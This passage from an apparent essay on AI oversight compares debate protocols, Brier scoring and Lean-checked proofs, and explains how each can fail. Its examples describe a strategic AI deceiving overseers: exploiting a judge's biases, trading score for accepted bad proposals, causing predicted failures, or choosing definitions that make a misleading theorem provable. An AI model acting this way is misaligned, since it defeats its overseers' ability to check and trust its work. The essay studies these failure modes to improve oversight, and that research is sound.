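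If the argument is stable and an honest prover can answer every claim in it, that prover is guaranteed a certain average reward. A prover who often answers wrongly gets less, because some estimator with moderately more computing power can limit its reward. Training takes on the order of ρᵈ debates to produce a useful signal, where d is the number of levels. With five levels, this is about 1,000 debates for the drug studies and 100,000 for the ten claims.

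A prover with a correct but unstable argument may lose. The overseer then rejects good work, which is usually safer than accepting bad work. Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected the definition of stability in a July 2026 revision, after three of them found an error in the main theorem of an earlier version.

A harder objection is that the proof shows only that a good estimator exists. The procedure that constructs it requires knowing the truth at each step, so nobody can run it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues can reply that the resulting estimator is small enough for ordinary training to find, but no experiment has yet confirmed this for their protocol. The bound on the estimator's size also contains the factor 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of claims at each level. This factor is 64 for two claims and about a billion for ten.

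These forms of debate do not require the human and the AIs to share a prior, but they do require a judge who gets the smallest claims right, because the theorems assume the judge's verdict is true. If the judge always believes official documentation, debaters will learn to cite outdated documentation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic human error among the problems they have not solved. Their guarantee also holds only on average over questions, so a prover may still be wrong about a rare one.

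### Paying for accurate probabilities

Where outcomes do become known, the overseer can make the AI's reward depend on them. Suppose the AI reports a probability q that a program is safe and pays a penalty of (q − y)², where y is 1 if the program proves safe and 0 if it doesn't. If the AI actually believes the probability is p, then:

expected penalty = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The AI can change only the first term, and it does best by setting q equal to p. This is true whatever the overseer believes, so the two don't need a common prior. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule. This one is the Brier score, which turns the squared error from earlier sections into a payment.

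The score also rewards knowledge, which a calibration test doesn't. The second term shrinks as the AI becomes more certain for good reasons, so an AI that cares only about its score will run the better test. In the example with 100 proposals, getting 20 bad ones accepted adds 15 points to the strategic AI's total Brier penalty, while telling the truth adds nothing. The AI prefers the truth to this strategy if avoiding those 15 points is worth more to it than 20 acceptances.

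The method can fail at that comparison. The penalty for a single program is never more than 1 point. The overseer can make each point worth more, but an AI that wants control of a power grid may want it more than any score. Training an AI on a score also doesn't guarantee that it cares about the score. And if the AI can affect the outcome, it can predict a failure and then cause it.

Missing outcomes are a smaller problem, at least when they are missing at random. If the overseer can investigate only one program in ten, they can multiply the penalties by ten to keep the expected penalty the same. This works only if the AI can't tell which programs the overseer will investigate. If nobody will ever learn the answer to a question, the overseer can't score what the AI said about it.

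### Proofs that a machine can check

An overseer can accept a machine-checked proof whatever the AI's motives. Lean is a programming language in which people and AIs can write mathematical statements and their proofs, and a computer checks every step. De Moura (2026) writes in *Lean* that the system relies on a small trusted core and that people can export proofs and check them independently. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes how this lets mathematicians who have never met work on the same proof. An overseer and an AI can likewise agree on a theorem without a common prior, a record of outcomes or any reason to trust each other.

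The overseer still has to know which theorem the computer has checked. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by a mathematician, examines this problem in the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026, about 45% of which came with Lean code. For around 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code doesn't state the paper's main result, though OpenAI had never said that it did. One paper gives a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper.

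Even a short statement can mislead. Xena gives two lines of Lean that look like Fermat's Last Theorem, that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3. But Lean counts 0 among the natural numbers, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Anyone who tried to prove it would soon find the mistake. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If an AI proves that its program never crashes on any input that passes a validity check, but the check rejects every input, the proof is correct but gives the overseer no assurance.

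Xena agrees that a statement is usually much shorter than its proof and that an expert in Lean can usually read it, but gives exceptions. The company Axiom has produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest proofs in mathematics. The statement alone depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. The author thinks that by far the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. This is reasonable evidence against accidental mistakes, but it would be much weaker against a strategic AI, which could choose definitions that made its theorem provable.

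Running the check also takes some care. Anthropic asked the same author to look at its Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which was 13 million lines long. The author's own computer ran out of memory, and the author needed a borrowed machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory to confirm that the code compiled. It is safer to run such code in isolation, because code written by an AI could in theory delete the user's files. The checker could also be wrong, since Lean has had a bug that affected its soundness, but a second, independent checker would reduce that risk.

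The hardest part of proving most software safe is writing down what "safe" means. A proof that a program never crashes doesn't show that it keeps customers' data private, unless privacy is part of the statement being proved. Mathematical claims are often too delicate to be stable, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring debaters to supply Lean proofs for those claims and debate the rest.

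### What the overseer has to be able to check

| Arrangement | What the overseer must be able to check | Common prior? | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several competing AIs | How well each AI's advice serves them, and whether the AIs' biases offset one another | Yes | The AIs share a bias |
| Telling the AI less | How often each known type of case turns out well | No | The case is of a new type |
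| Prover-estimator debate | One small claim at the end, without systematic error | No | The judge has a bias, or the argument is unstable |
| Scoring rule | What actually happened | No | Nobody learns the outcome, or the AI wants something more than its score |
| Machine-checked proof | The statement, its definitions and the checker | No | The statement leaves out what matters |

Only debate and proof help with a single case that has no precedent and no visible outcome, and they suit different questions. If the overseer can state exactly what the payments program must never do, they should ask for a proof that it never will, which requires no opinion about the AI's character. A ten-year research plan can't be written as a theorem, so the overseer would have to rely on a debate that ends in a claim small enough for them to judge. They would also have to trust that their judgement isn't wrong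 in a way that both debaters have learned to predict.
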